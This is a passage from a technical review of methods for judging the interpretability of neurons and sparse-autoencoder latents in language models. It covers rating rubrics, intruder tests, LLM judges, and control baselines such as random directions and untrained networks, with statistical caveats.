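Five of the rubric's 14 points concern the unit's inputs and three concern its outputs. The other six depend on the rater's confidence and on how narrow the interpretation is. The output points suit the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. In a deep model, an early-layer latent with clear examples could lose all three, because its logit-effect table omits effects that pass through later layers. Studies that use the rubric on deeper models should report the input and output scores separately.

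Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, did all the rating without knowing which units were latents and which were neurons. The researchers divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 bands of equal width and sampled examples from them. Jermyn scored each band separately against the interpretation he had formed from the whole range. He scored 412 bands from 162 units, an average of about 2.5 per unit.

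The median band from a latent scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. One rater's strictness could easily move either median by a few points, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The score of 12 does not describe a typical activation, however, because bands of equal width overrepresent the rare strong activations. The researchers also left out the latents that never or almost never fired, about 11 per cent of the dictionary. Anyone who repeats the study should report how many units they left out and why.

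Raters may be able to tell neurons from latents even when the labels are hidden. Neurons tend to fire on far more text than latents do, and a rater who has seen hundreds of dashboards may recognise the difference. When comparing two kinds of unit, it helps to remove firing rates from the dashboards and to ask raters afterwards to guess where each unit came from.

A quick rating can also miss a real pattern. Three latents in the same dictionary respond to base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. One prefers letters and another prefers digits, but the third seemed to follow no rule. The researchers then noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. When they decoded its strongest examples, they found ordinary text, which was absent from the strongest examples of the other two. A rater with two minutes would probably have labeled the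 third latent "base64", which is true of all three.

### Comparing dictionaries with blinded ratings

Google DeepMind researchers used simpler scales to check whether new kinds of autoencoder produce latents that are as easy to interpret as those from older kinds. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced an autoencoder that computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Raters looked at a dashboard for each latent, wrote an explanation if they could find one, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the latent was interpretable. They were asked to give particular weight to the examples that activated the latent most strongly.

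Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven judged 192 from Gemma 7B, in random order and without knowing the design or the layer. They were also not supposed to know which part of the layer a latent came from, but because of a debugging problem they rated the latents from Gemma's attention layers separately. This did not reveal a latent's design, so it probably did little harm to the comparison.

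The researchers paired each rating of a latent from a gated autoencoder with a rating of one from an ordinary autoencoder, keeping the rater, model, layer and part of the layer the same. Pairing avoids the problem that Elhage and colleagues ran into, because a strict rater is strict with both latents. With "No" counted as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, the gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, equivalent to one latent in every seven or eight moving up a grade. The 90 per cent confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.26, and the p-value was 0.06. The researchers concluded that gated latents are at least comparable, but could not say that they are better.

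Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, repeated the procedure with a third design, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. They picked 81 autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, covering three designs, three layers, three places within each layer and three levels of sparsity. Five raters each judged one latent from every autoencoder, giving 405 ratings. This time the raters saw examples from the whole activation range and decided whether the latent was "mostly monosemantic", that is, had mostly one meaning. The three designs got similar ratings.

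"Similar" results could still include fairly large differences. Each design had 135 ratings, so the share of latents rated "Yes" could differ by about 12 percentage points between two designs through chance alone. A researcher would need almost 400 latents from each dictionary to reliably distinguish true rates of 50 and 60 per cent. Pairing reduces that number only to the extent that raters, layers and models explain the variation in ratings.

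None of these scales has a natural chance level. Researchers can't tell how often raters would find a theme in unrelated texts unless they also include units that should have no meaning, such as random directions.

### Finding the intruder

The intruder test comes from research on topic models, programs that sort the words of a large document collection into topics. Researchers had usually judged these models by how well they predicted unseen documents, and assumed that the topics made sense to people. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested this assumption by showing people six words in random order. Five were the most probable words in a topic and the sixth was an intruder, so someone guessing at random would pick the intruder one time in six.

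In the list dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, almost everyone picks "apple". In a list such as car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, people can only guess. Chang and colleagues chose intruders that were improbable in the topic but probable in some other topic, so that nobody could spot them just because they were rare. Eight online workers judged each topic, at 7 to 15 cents per batch of ten tasks. A topic's score was the share of workers who found the intruder.

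The model that usually predicted unseen documents best produced the topics that people found least coherent. Part of this result may come from the test, whose difficulty depends on where the intruders come from. The model allows topics to be related, so an intruder taken from a related topic could fit in well.

A topic can also score below chance, which is one in six. One topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers noticed the political theme and chose "taxis" as the odd one out, although it was one of the topic's central words in the model.

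Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to latents. They wanted a measure that doesn't require anyone to put a latent's meaning into words, since a bad description can make a clear latent look obscure. They trained autoencoders on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and tested 56 latents, about 14 from each layer. Each trial went as follows:

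1. Sort the latent's activations by strength, divide them into ten equal groups, or deciles, and pick one decile at random.
2. Draw four activating extracts of 32 tokens from that decile, and mark the tokens on which the latent fires.
3. Draw an intruder of the same length from texts that activate other latents but not this one, and mark random tokens in it, about as many as in an average activating extract.
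4. Show the five extracts in a numbered list and ask which one is the intruder.

People found the intruder in 65 per cent of trials on average, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 78 per cent when the activating extracts came from the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. Accuracy was up to 20 per cent lower for extracts from the weakest decile than for those from the strongest, but still well above chance. The most interpretable latents stayed above 75 per cent in every decile, so their weak activations carried information too.

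The human participants were Paulo and Belrose themselves. They had designed the test, knew how latents behave and had a stake in the result, so other readers might score lower. They also saw each latent in many trials. They shuffled the latents to limit learning between trials, but over several hundred trials they may still have come to recognise some. The language models they tested started afresh on each trial, which may be one reason the human scores were mostly higher.

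### What the test rewards

A latent can score highly without having a single meaning. Suppose a latent fires equally often on recipes and on tax law, and the rater recognises both subjects. The four activating extracts will all be about the same subject one time in eight, and will split two and two three times in eight. In both cases the rater can find the intruder because it is the only extract that doesn't share its subject with another. In the other half of the trials, the split is three to one, and the rater has to guess between the lone extract and the intruder. The latent's expected score is therefore 75 per cent, which is higher than the average in the study.

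The marked tokens can also help raters find the intruder. In an activating extract, they often have something in common, while those in the intruder are random. A rater may notice marks on "of" and half of a surname before noticing what the other extracts are about. This would be consistent with human intruder scores correlating more strongly with fuzzing than with detection, two tests of written descriptions. The correlation was 0.69 with fuzzing, which depends on the marked tokens, and 0.50 with detection, which depends on the whole extract.

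All three base64 latents would score close to 100 per cent, because most intruders would be ordinary prose, which anyone can tell from a string of random characters. A rater could get every trial right without learning how the three latents differ. Drawing the intruders from texts that activate the most similar latents would test whether raters had learned this, but it would also lower the scores and make them hard to compare with those of Paulo and Belrose.

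### Intruders from another decile

Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five extracts activate the latent but one comes from a different decile, to test whether a latent's meaning changes with the strength of its activation. If a latent only detects whether something is present, extracts from different deciles should look alike, and accuracy should stay near 20 per cent. If the latent measures a degree, such as how formal a text is, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones. Accuracy should also be the same whether the intruder is the stronger or the weaker extract.

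The results fit neither account. The only rater was a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rather than a person. When four extracts came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest, the model found the intruder 51 per cent of the time. When the four came from a low decile, it did no better than chance with any intruder, and it found a high-decile intruder only about 13 per cent of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents are not simple detectors of one thing.

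The imbalance makes sense if the strong extracts show a theme clearly and the weak ones show it faintly or not at all. One weak extract stands out among four strong ones. Among four weak extracts, the strong one may look like the best example of whatever they share, so the rater picks one of the others. The workers who chose "taxis" made a similar mistake. A rater with no information would score at chance, but one who looks for the wrong kind of difference can score lower.

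### How many trials a unit needs

The people in the main test saw most latents in 10 to 20 trials, and a few in only eight. A rater who finds the intruder in six of eight trials scores 75 per cent. The table gives the range of true accuracies consistent with that score at the 95 per cent level, and shows how the range narrows with more trials.

| Trials | Intruders found | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
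| 8 | 6 | 75% | 41–93% |
| 16 | 12 | 75% | 51–90% |
| 48 | 36 | 75% | 61–85% |
| 100 | 75 | 75% | 66–82% |

Paulo and Belrose sort latents into five classes of interpretability, each 20 points wide. After eight trials, the latent in the example could belong to any of the top three classes, and after 48 trials it could still belong to either of the top two. Running 10 to 20 trials also gives only one or two per activation decile, too few to show how one latent's clarity changes with activation strength.

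Eight trials are enough to rule out pure guessing, though. A guesser would find six or more intruders in about one of every 800 sets of eight trials. In a forced-choice task with two options, a guesser would get six or more right out of eight about 14 per cent of the time. Each intruder trial is more informative because a guess is less likely to be right. A score of four out of eight is less convincing, because a guesser gets four or more 5.6 per cent of the time. If all 56 latents were meaningless, about three would score that well.

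The average over many latents is much more reliable than any single score. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 25 points, the average for 56 latents is accurate to within about 7 points. Researchers should therefore test many latents with a few trials each to compare dictionaries, but run 50 trials or more to certify a particular latent.

Having few trials per latent also limits how closely two raters' scores can correlate. In a smaller test with 40 latents and three to five trials per latent, two people's scores correlated at 0.87. If they had seen different trials, noise would probably have kept the correlation below about 0.7. They presumably judged the same five extracts, so their agreement may partly reflect how easy those extracts were.

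### Language models as raters

Language models can supply the missing trials cheaply. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged each latent in 50 trials, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. With 10 to 20 human trials per latent, noise would probably keep the correlation just below 0.9 even for a perfect substitute. Weaker models did worse. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27 per cent of the time, and its scores correlated at 0.64 with the human scores.

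In the smaller test, Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's, and both people were experts on this kind of latent. So it is not clear that a model's agreement with people in general is as high as the headline figure.

A language model can also rate whole dashboards. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) tested a compressed autoencoder in which each latent's direction uses only a few of the layer's dimensions. The sample had 75 latents from one layer of Pythia-70M, 25 from each of three autoencoders. One was an ordinary autoencoder, one used 200 of the layer's 512 dimensions per latent, and one used only seven. Mendoza-Smith drew the latents evenly from four bands of firing rate so that neither rare nor frequent latents would dominate any autoencoder's sample.

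Each dashboard showed only the 15 strongest contexts, in windows of 16 tokens with the active token highlighted. An anonymous number replaced anything that could identify the source, including the firing rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated the coherence of each set from 1 to 5 and either gave a label of one to three words or answered that there was no clear concept. Each model rated every dashboard three times.

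| Autoencoder | Mean coherence | 95% interval | Latents given a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.59 | 3.21–3.96 | 100% |
| 200 dimensions per latent | 3.72 | 3.34–4.06 | 96% |
| 7 dimensions per latent | 2.83 | 2.43–3.27 | 84% |

The ratings separate the most compressed autoencoder from the other two, but they can't separate those two from each other. The two judges' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74, which suggests that they were responding to something in the dashboards. No person rated the dashboards, so it isn't known whether people would agree with the judges. The judges could also agree and still be wrong. Both saw only the strongest examples, so both would have missed the same weak activations, and they may share habits such as treating a repeated word as a sign of coherence.

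A correlation between scores also doesn't show whether the judges agree on labels, since two judges could both give a dashboard 4 out of 5 while naming different concepts. The judges found a concept for every latent of the ordinary autoencoder, so the label rate may partly reflect their tendency to name something. Repeating each rating three times adds little, because the researcher set the models to vary their answers as little as possible. Rating a second set of examples from the same latent would be a better check.

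### What each method measures and costs

An intruder trial contains about 160 tokens, or 120 words. Reading 15 trials for one latent takes about nine minutes, whereas Elhage and colleagues allowed one or two minutes for a whole neuron. The table compares the methods for a single unit.

| Method | Cost per unit | Score from guessing | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no rating, as by Elhage and colleagues | 1–2 minutes | none | Whether one rule seems to explain the strongest activations |
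| 14-point rubric, as by Bricken and colleagues | longer, with a separate score for each band | none | How well one interpretation fits the inputs and outputs |
| Intruder test, as by Paulo and Belrose | about 9 minutes for 15 trials | 20% | Whether activating texts resemble each other more than they resemble other texts |
| Model ratings, as by Mendoza-Smith | six model calls | none | Whether the strongest examples look coherent to two models |

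A rater who calls a unit coherent is not making a prediction that can be checked on new texts. An intruder trial has a right answer, but a rater can find it by sensing which texts are alike, without stating a concept. To find out whether a reader's interpretation predicts the unit's activations, a researcher has to fix the interpretation first and then test it on texts it was not based on. The automated part of *Jumping Ahead* did not meet this standard, because a language model described each latent from a set of texts and then predicted the latent's activations on the same texts, though without seeing the values again. Bricken and colleagues used different texts for the two steps.

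Even success on unseen texts may be a weak sign that a unit is useful. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. They scored a sample of each autoencoder's latents with a form of the detection test, then compared the scores with how well the latents could steer the model's writing. The rank agreement between the two was 0.298 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a random pair of these autoencoders, the one with the higher interpretability score would steer better about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

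The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for the sparsest autoencoders, and roughly zero or negative for those with hundreds of latents active on each token. The correlation disappeared when Wang and colleagues kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token.

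## Comparing against random directions and untrained networks

A set of examples with a shared theme is good evidence about a unit only if a meaningless unit would usually look worse. In image models, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that it didn't. They collected the held-out images that activated a neuron most, then did the same for random directions, which weight all the neurons in a layer at random. In both cases they looked for

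x′ = the image x with the largest φ(x) · v

where φ(x) is the list of the layer's activations on x and v is the direction, which for a single neuron puts all the weight on that neuron.

In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the images that most activated one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those that most activated one random direction shared a round stroke at the top. In AlexNet, a classifier of photographs, neurons and random directions produced similarly coherent sets. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons. But their evidence could also mean that the test is too weak, because people can find a theme in the top images for almost any neuron or direction. They judged the images by eye and gave no counts, so a blind rating might have found a difference they missed.

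### Rotating a layer

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the eye with a fixed list of concepts. They used images with labels on individual pixels for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit they marked the positions where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent, and compared the marked area with the area of each concept:

IoU = (area both marked and labelled) / (area marked, labelled or both)

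A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if this score exceeded 0.04. The threshold is stricter than it sounds. If a concept covers 5 per cent of the pixels and a unit marks 0.5 per cent, the unit can score at most 0.1, and about 42 per cent of its marked area must fall on the concept for it to pass. If the marked area were unrelated to the concept, only about 5 per cent of it would fall there.

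They then mixed the 256 channels of an AlexNet layer with a random rotation. To build the rotation, they filled a 256-by-256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers and adjusted its rows or columns until they were all perpendicular and of length one. Each new unit is a random mixture of the old ones, but the layer loses no information, since multiplying by the matrix's transpose restores the original channels. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, whereas it should have stayed about the same if every direction were as readable as a neuron. Smaller rotations caused smaller falls, and in the journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), rotation also significantly reduced interpretability in a second network.

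The 80 per cent drop is in the number of distinct concepts. Ten rotated units that all matched "sky" would count once, so the share of readable units may have fallen by less. Still, the two studies are compatible, because ten images can share a round stroke or an outdoor setting even if the direction fits no concept well across thousands of images.

### Building a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem, because methods that include probes and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing every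 explanation against an explicit alternative. For dashboards, there are four practical alternatives:

| Control | How to build it | What stays intact | What an equal score would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | Draw the extracts at random from the same corpus | The corpus, the page and the reader | Readers find themes in anything |
| Random directions | Draw the weights from a normal distribution and scale the result to length one | The trained network and the corpus | The theme comes from how the layer arranges its inputs |
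| Untrained network | Redraw or shuffle the network's weights, then repeat the whole procedure | The architecture, the corpus and the training of any dictionary | The network didn't need training to produce the score |
| Frozen dictionary | Fix part of an autoencoder at random values and train the rest | The trained network | The autoencoder didn't need to learn that part |

The control should go through the same steps as the real units and appear among them without a label. Random directions usually have a positive activation on about half of all tokens, while an SAE latent may fire on one in a thousand. To hide this difference from a reader comparing the two, the random directions need a threshold that makes them fire as often as the latents.

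### One BERT neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, used two of these controls together. They studied BERT's final layer, which represents a sentence by 768 activations at a special marker before its first word, and called each of the 768 positions a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

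On Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. In the question-answering passages, they described events that began with a date, including an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have confidently given the neuron a clear label.

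To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators judge sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the strongest examples for a neuron, some held the strongest for a random direction, and some held random sentences from one corpus. A pattern had to appear in at least three of the ten sentences to count.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
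|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The patterns for neurons and random directions were also about equally strong. In sets with a pattern, an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences fitted it for neurons, 6.9 for random directions and 5.1 for random sentences. So BERT's activations do group sentences in ways that people recognise, but neurons do this no better than random directions.

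The samples are small, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 61 to 91 per cent for neurons and 66 to 91 per cent for random directions, so the true rates could differ by almost 20 points in either direction. Both differ from the rate for random sentences by far more than chance would explain.

The researchers did the annotation themselves. They knew which corpus a set came from but not whether it was random or contained the strongest examples. Knowing the corpus could have led them to expect certain patterns, but this would have affected all three kinds of set. The six annotators also differed widely in how many patterns they found, from 0.56 to 1.6 per set of sentences.

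The 14 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because two annotators had to agree and people usually read dashboards alone. Going by the table, a single annotator found a pattern in a random set 33 per cent of the time, which is an estimate of how often a reader will see a theme where there is none.

The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. This figure probably comes from fewer than 25 neurons, because covering 25 neurons in every corpus would have taken 100 sets and there were only 25 (5 from Quora, 8 from the question-answering passages, 6 from Wikipedia and 6 from the novels). The conclusion that labels change with the corpus doesn't depend on the exact average, and later work on SAE latents supports it. For example, one latent seemed to represent bacteria on one corpus and computer viruses on another.

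### Three proposed causes

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to the corpora, the geometry of BERT's activations, and the annotators.

Each corpus occupies its own region of the activation space, and a linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its activations. Pooling the corpora wouldn't necessarily help. The researchers compared the range of each neuron's ten strongest activations in one corpus with the range in another, and the ranges overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the rest, all ten activations from one corpus exceeded all ten from the other, so a top-ten panel drawn from both would show sentences from only one.

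Sentences with similar meanings also lie close together, so if the strongest sentence for a direction is about algebra, several others near it probably are too. The panel will then look like an algebra detector even if moving further in that direction doesn't generally lead to more algebra. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances matched better for directions with a pattern (an average score of 0.026) than for directions without one (0.010), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But both scores are close to zero on a scale from 0 to 1, so the result supports local clustering as a cause of the patterns but doesn't show that it explains most of them.

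Outliers make the problem worse. On Quora, the 1 per cent of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48 per cent of top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. A reader can check for such outliers by searching for the same extract on other units' pages. Outliers don't fully explain the illusion, which remained when the researchers removed the most distant 10 per cent of sentences.

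Some directions did keep their meaning across corpora. The researchers divided sentences into five bands by activation and looked for words whose frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. In any one corpus, between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs had a steady trend, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent had one in all four corpora. This is still far more than chance would produce, but most of the trends held only in some corpora. The researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

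### Why almost any direction gets a theme

A simple case shows how the sentences that most strongly activate an arbitrary direction can share a topic. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and a corpus has six topics with 100 sentences each. The sentences' activations form six clusters, one per topic, with centres evenly spaced around a circle of radius 10. Within each cluster, the activations vary around the centre with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

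An arrow drawn at random from the centre of the circle might point 10 degrees to one side of the cooking cluster. A sentence's activation is its position along the arrow. The centre of the cooking cluster is at 10 × cos 10°, or 9.8, and the centre of the next closest cluster, about sport, is at 10 × cos 50°, or 6.4. The strongest of 100 sentences is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above its cluster's centre, and the tenth strongest about 1.3. The ten strongest cooking sentences therefore have activations above about 11, while the strongest sport sentence reaches about 9, so all ten extracts on the dashboard will be about cooking.

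About three quarters of random arrows would give this kind of result, because the top ten examples typically all come from one cluster unless the arrow points almost midway between two. A reader would call the unit a cooking detector, yet nobody trained it to detect anything, and sport sentences activate it at more than half its maximum. If a second corpus had six other topics, the same arrow would point closest to one of those and get a different label, as neuron 221 did.

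In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every cluster, so the cluster centres are much closer together along it. Whether the top ten examples share a theme then depends on how compact the clusters are compared with their distance from the centre. If the clusters are loose, the top ten will come from several of them and may look mixed. The results for BERT suggest that its sentence representations are clustered tightly enough to produce themes along most directions.

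### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Random directions test whether a unit stands out within a trained network. To test whether the network's training matters at all, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia family, with models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

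- the ordinary trained model
- the model with every weight replaced by random numbers, using the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
- the same, but keeping the trained weights that turn tokens into activations at the start and activations into token scores at the end
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's starting activations, so that even the same word looked different every time

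They trained the autoencoders on 100 million tokens, sampled 100 latents from each, and used the fuzzing test to score a language model's descriptions of those latents. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked extract above an incorrectly marked one, so chance performance is 0.5.

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained version and the three versions with random weights overlapped, while the noise version stayed near chance. In smaller models, the trained version scored more clearly above the others. This agrees with a control by Bricken and colleagues, in which automated scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

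The likely reason is that a random network still receives real text. Every occurrence of "the" starts with the same activations, and random weights turn them into other activations without erasing the difference between "the" and "cat". An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent for "the", which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a formula. If a layer's input is a sparse combination of concepts, x = Dz, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

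Wx = (WD)z

The concepts z are the same and only their directions have changed. The researchers also found that passing word vectors, or even pure noise, through a random two-layer network made them easier to represent with a few active latents. They did not determine whether preserving structure or creating it matters more in the full models.

One of their measurements did separate trained from random networks. For each latent they took its strongest examples and worked out what share pₜ of the total activation fell on each token t, then calculated the entropy:

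H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that fires only on "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers respond to ideas that many words can express. In the random models, it stayed low. High entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, because the noise version also had consistently high entropy. It is useful only when the latent also has a description that predicts when it fires.

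The difference between trained and untrained networks can be much larger when researchers know what the network should have learned. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Karvonen and others on a model trained to predict chess moves. The best SAEs for that model scored 0.48 on how well single latents detected properties of the board, and 0.85 on reconstructing the position. SAEs for an untrained model of the same design scored 0.11 and 0.01.

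An easy target can make a score misleading. A simple classifier scored 0.89 on castling rights using the untrained model's activations, because castling rights correlate with how many moves the game has lasted. At the trained model's first layer, the board reconstruction score was 0.52, but it dropped to 0.01 when the researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares. Many pieces stay where they began, so a latent could help reconstruct the board without tracking the game.

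### Dictionaries with random parts

The last control keeps the trained network but restricts what the autoencoder can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three versions of this control in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines how strongly each latent fires, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. The first version fixed the directions at random values. The second, called "soft-frozen", let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The third fixed the encoder's weights, so training could change only the activation thresholds and the directions.

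The researchers trained these autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens. They drew the random starting directions either uniformly or with the same covariance as the layer's activations. The table shows the share of the activations' variance that each version reconstructed. It also shows a score for changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others, for example moving Paris to Japan while its residents still speak French. The two score columns are for different autoencoder designs, both with about 160 latents active per token.

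| Version | Reconstruction | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The detection test gave the result that matters most for dashboards. For each of 200 latents, the judge sorted 50 activating and 50 random extracts, using a description based on up to 15 of the strongest activating extracts. It was right 90 per cent of the time for fully trained autoencoders and 87 per cent for the soft-frozen ones. Some of the latents the researchers inspected had clear descriptions, such as words for kindness or expressions about future deadlines.

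The soft-frozen latents aren't fully random, so they don't show that random latents are as readable as learned ones. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. Two random directions in the layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that turns 37 degrees towards a concept can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, roughly 30 times as much. The encoder was also free to learn which tokens activate each latent, and this determines the examples panel.

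The frozen encoder is the harder control for a dashboard, because each latent's activations depend on a random projection with a learned threshold. Only about 30 per cent of those latents scored above 0.7. That is still a concern, because someone browsing the dictionary for good examples would find thousands of latents with respectable descriptions, even though their encoder directions are random.

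Searching a large dictionary can also inflate scores on tests that use labelled concepts, as with the bird labels, because some latents may match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues picked the latent that best distinguished, for example, positive from negative reviews, and measured its accuracy. The fully trained version scored 0.72 and the soft-frozen one 0.69. Shi and colleagues report that the gap grew to between 3.0 and 7.9 per cent of the trained score when the best five latents were used together.

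Other tests separate the trained and control versions more clearly. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Makelov and others on a GPT-2 sentence-completion task, where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Changing a few latents controlled the answer much less effectively with frozen random directions than with learned ones. Shi and colleagues also point out that in the other two layers Korznikov and colleagues tested, the fact-editing scores of trained and control versions were all close to 0.5, so nearly all the evidence from that test comes from Gemma's middle layer.

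Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When concepts varied in frequency, as real ones do, the autoencoders explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all of them for the most common concepts. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a layer well while most of its latents point in the wrong directions, at least when concepts occur independently, as they did in this data.

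### Random directions and the case for neurons

Shone and Dunlap cite corpus dependence as one reason researchers gave up on reading neurons. The BERT study only weakly supports that decision, for two reasons. Its random directions looked just as coherent as its neurons, which is a reason to distrust panels of top examples for any kind of unit, not only neurons. Its "neurons" were also positions in the output of BERT's final layer, whereas the recent argument for readable neurons concerns the units inside a layer's MLP.

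In their November 2026 study of the MLP neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues group each neuron's activations by cause and effect, and they include random directions as a baseline for that analysis. Without the baseline, a claim such as "most neurons have one main mode" could reflect the grouping method. If random directions also had one main mode, the finding would not be specific to neurons.

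Their prediction test needs the same comparison, because a description of the cooking unit in the worked example would also separate its extracts from random text.

Another of their results is harder to reproduce with arbitrary directions. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. A random rotation of the neurons would usually spread the activity evenly over all the new units, with strengths that follow a bell curve. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent would discard about 62 per cent of the total squared activation. The effect on the loss would have to be measured, but the neurons probably have a structure that a random set of directions lacks. This would make them a good basis for studying the model's computation, though each neuron's examples would still need checking.

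### What failing a control discredits

Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both argue that the usual scores are not enough to show that SAEs have learned something, but neither group concludes that SAEs learn nothing. If a trained and an untrained network both score 0.9, the score does not distinguish them, but a latent in the trained network may still represent something that the untrained one lacks.

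Even a latent from an untrained network can be a good detector. For example, one might fire only on Arabic script because random weights keep the initial activations of Arabic tokens distinct from those of other tokens. Its examples would be accurate, and a person could use them to predict its response to new text, but they would not show that the model had learned about Arabic. With untrained output weights, the latent's direction would have no systematic tendency to promote Arabic tokens, whereas the trained model's Arabic latent does promote them. The logit-effect table is therefore better evidence of learning than the examples panel.

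The choice of control therefore depends on the claim. Random inputs are enough to test whether a reader sees themes in anything. Testing whether a neuron is a better unit than other combinations of neurons requires random directions, and testing whether the model learned a concept requires an untrained network. Testing whether it helps to train a dictionary requires a comparison with a frozen dictionary.

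Researchers can also use controls to judge a single unit, by scoring it and, say, 99 control units in the same way and counting how many controls do at least as well. If k of them do, the chance of a meaningless unit ranking that high is (k + 1) / 100, so a unit that beats every control passes at the 1 per cent level. That is reasonable evidence for a unit the researcher chose in advance. It is much weaker for one found by browsing, because in a dictionary of 73,728 meaningless latents, about 737 would pass by chance on average.

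## What the strongest examples leave out

A latent that outperforms every control can still be easy to misread, because its examples panel shows only texts on which it fires strongly. The panel doesn't show how often the latent fails to fire when the concept is present, or how it behaves at ordinary activation strengths.

A reader can sometimes put a ceiling on sensitivity, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. It follows from three other quantities:

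sensitivity = specificity × firing rate / frequency of the concept

Suppose a latent fires on 0.01 per cent of tokens, its examples all come from legal contracts, and contracts make up 0.2 per cent of the corpus. Even if it never fires outside contracts, it fires on at most 5 per cent of contract tokens. This low coverage is not a defect if the latent responds only to, say, the names of the parties, so the relevant frequency is that of the tokens the label covers. Dashboards print the firing rate but not the concept's frequency, which the reader has to estimate.

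### Measuring missed occurrences

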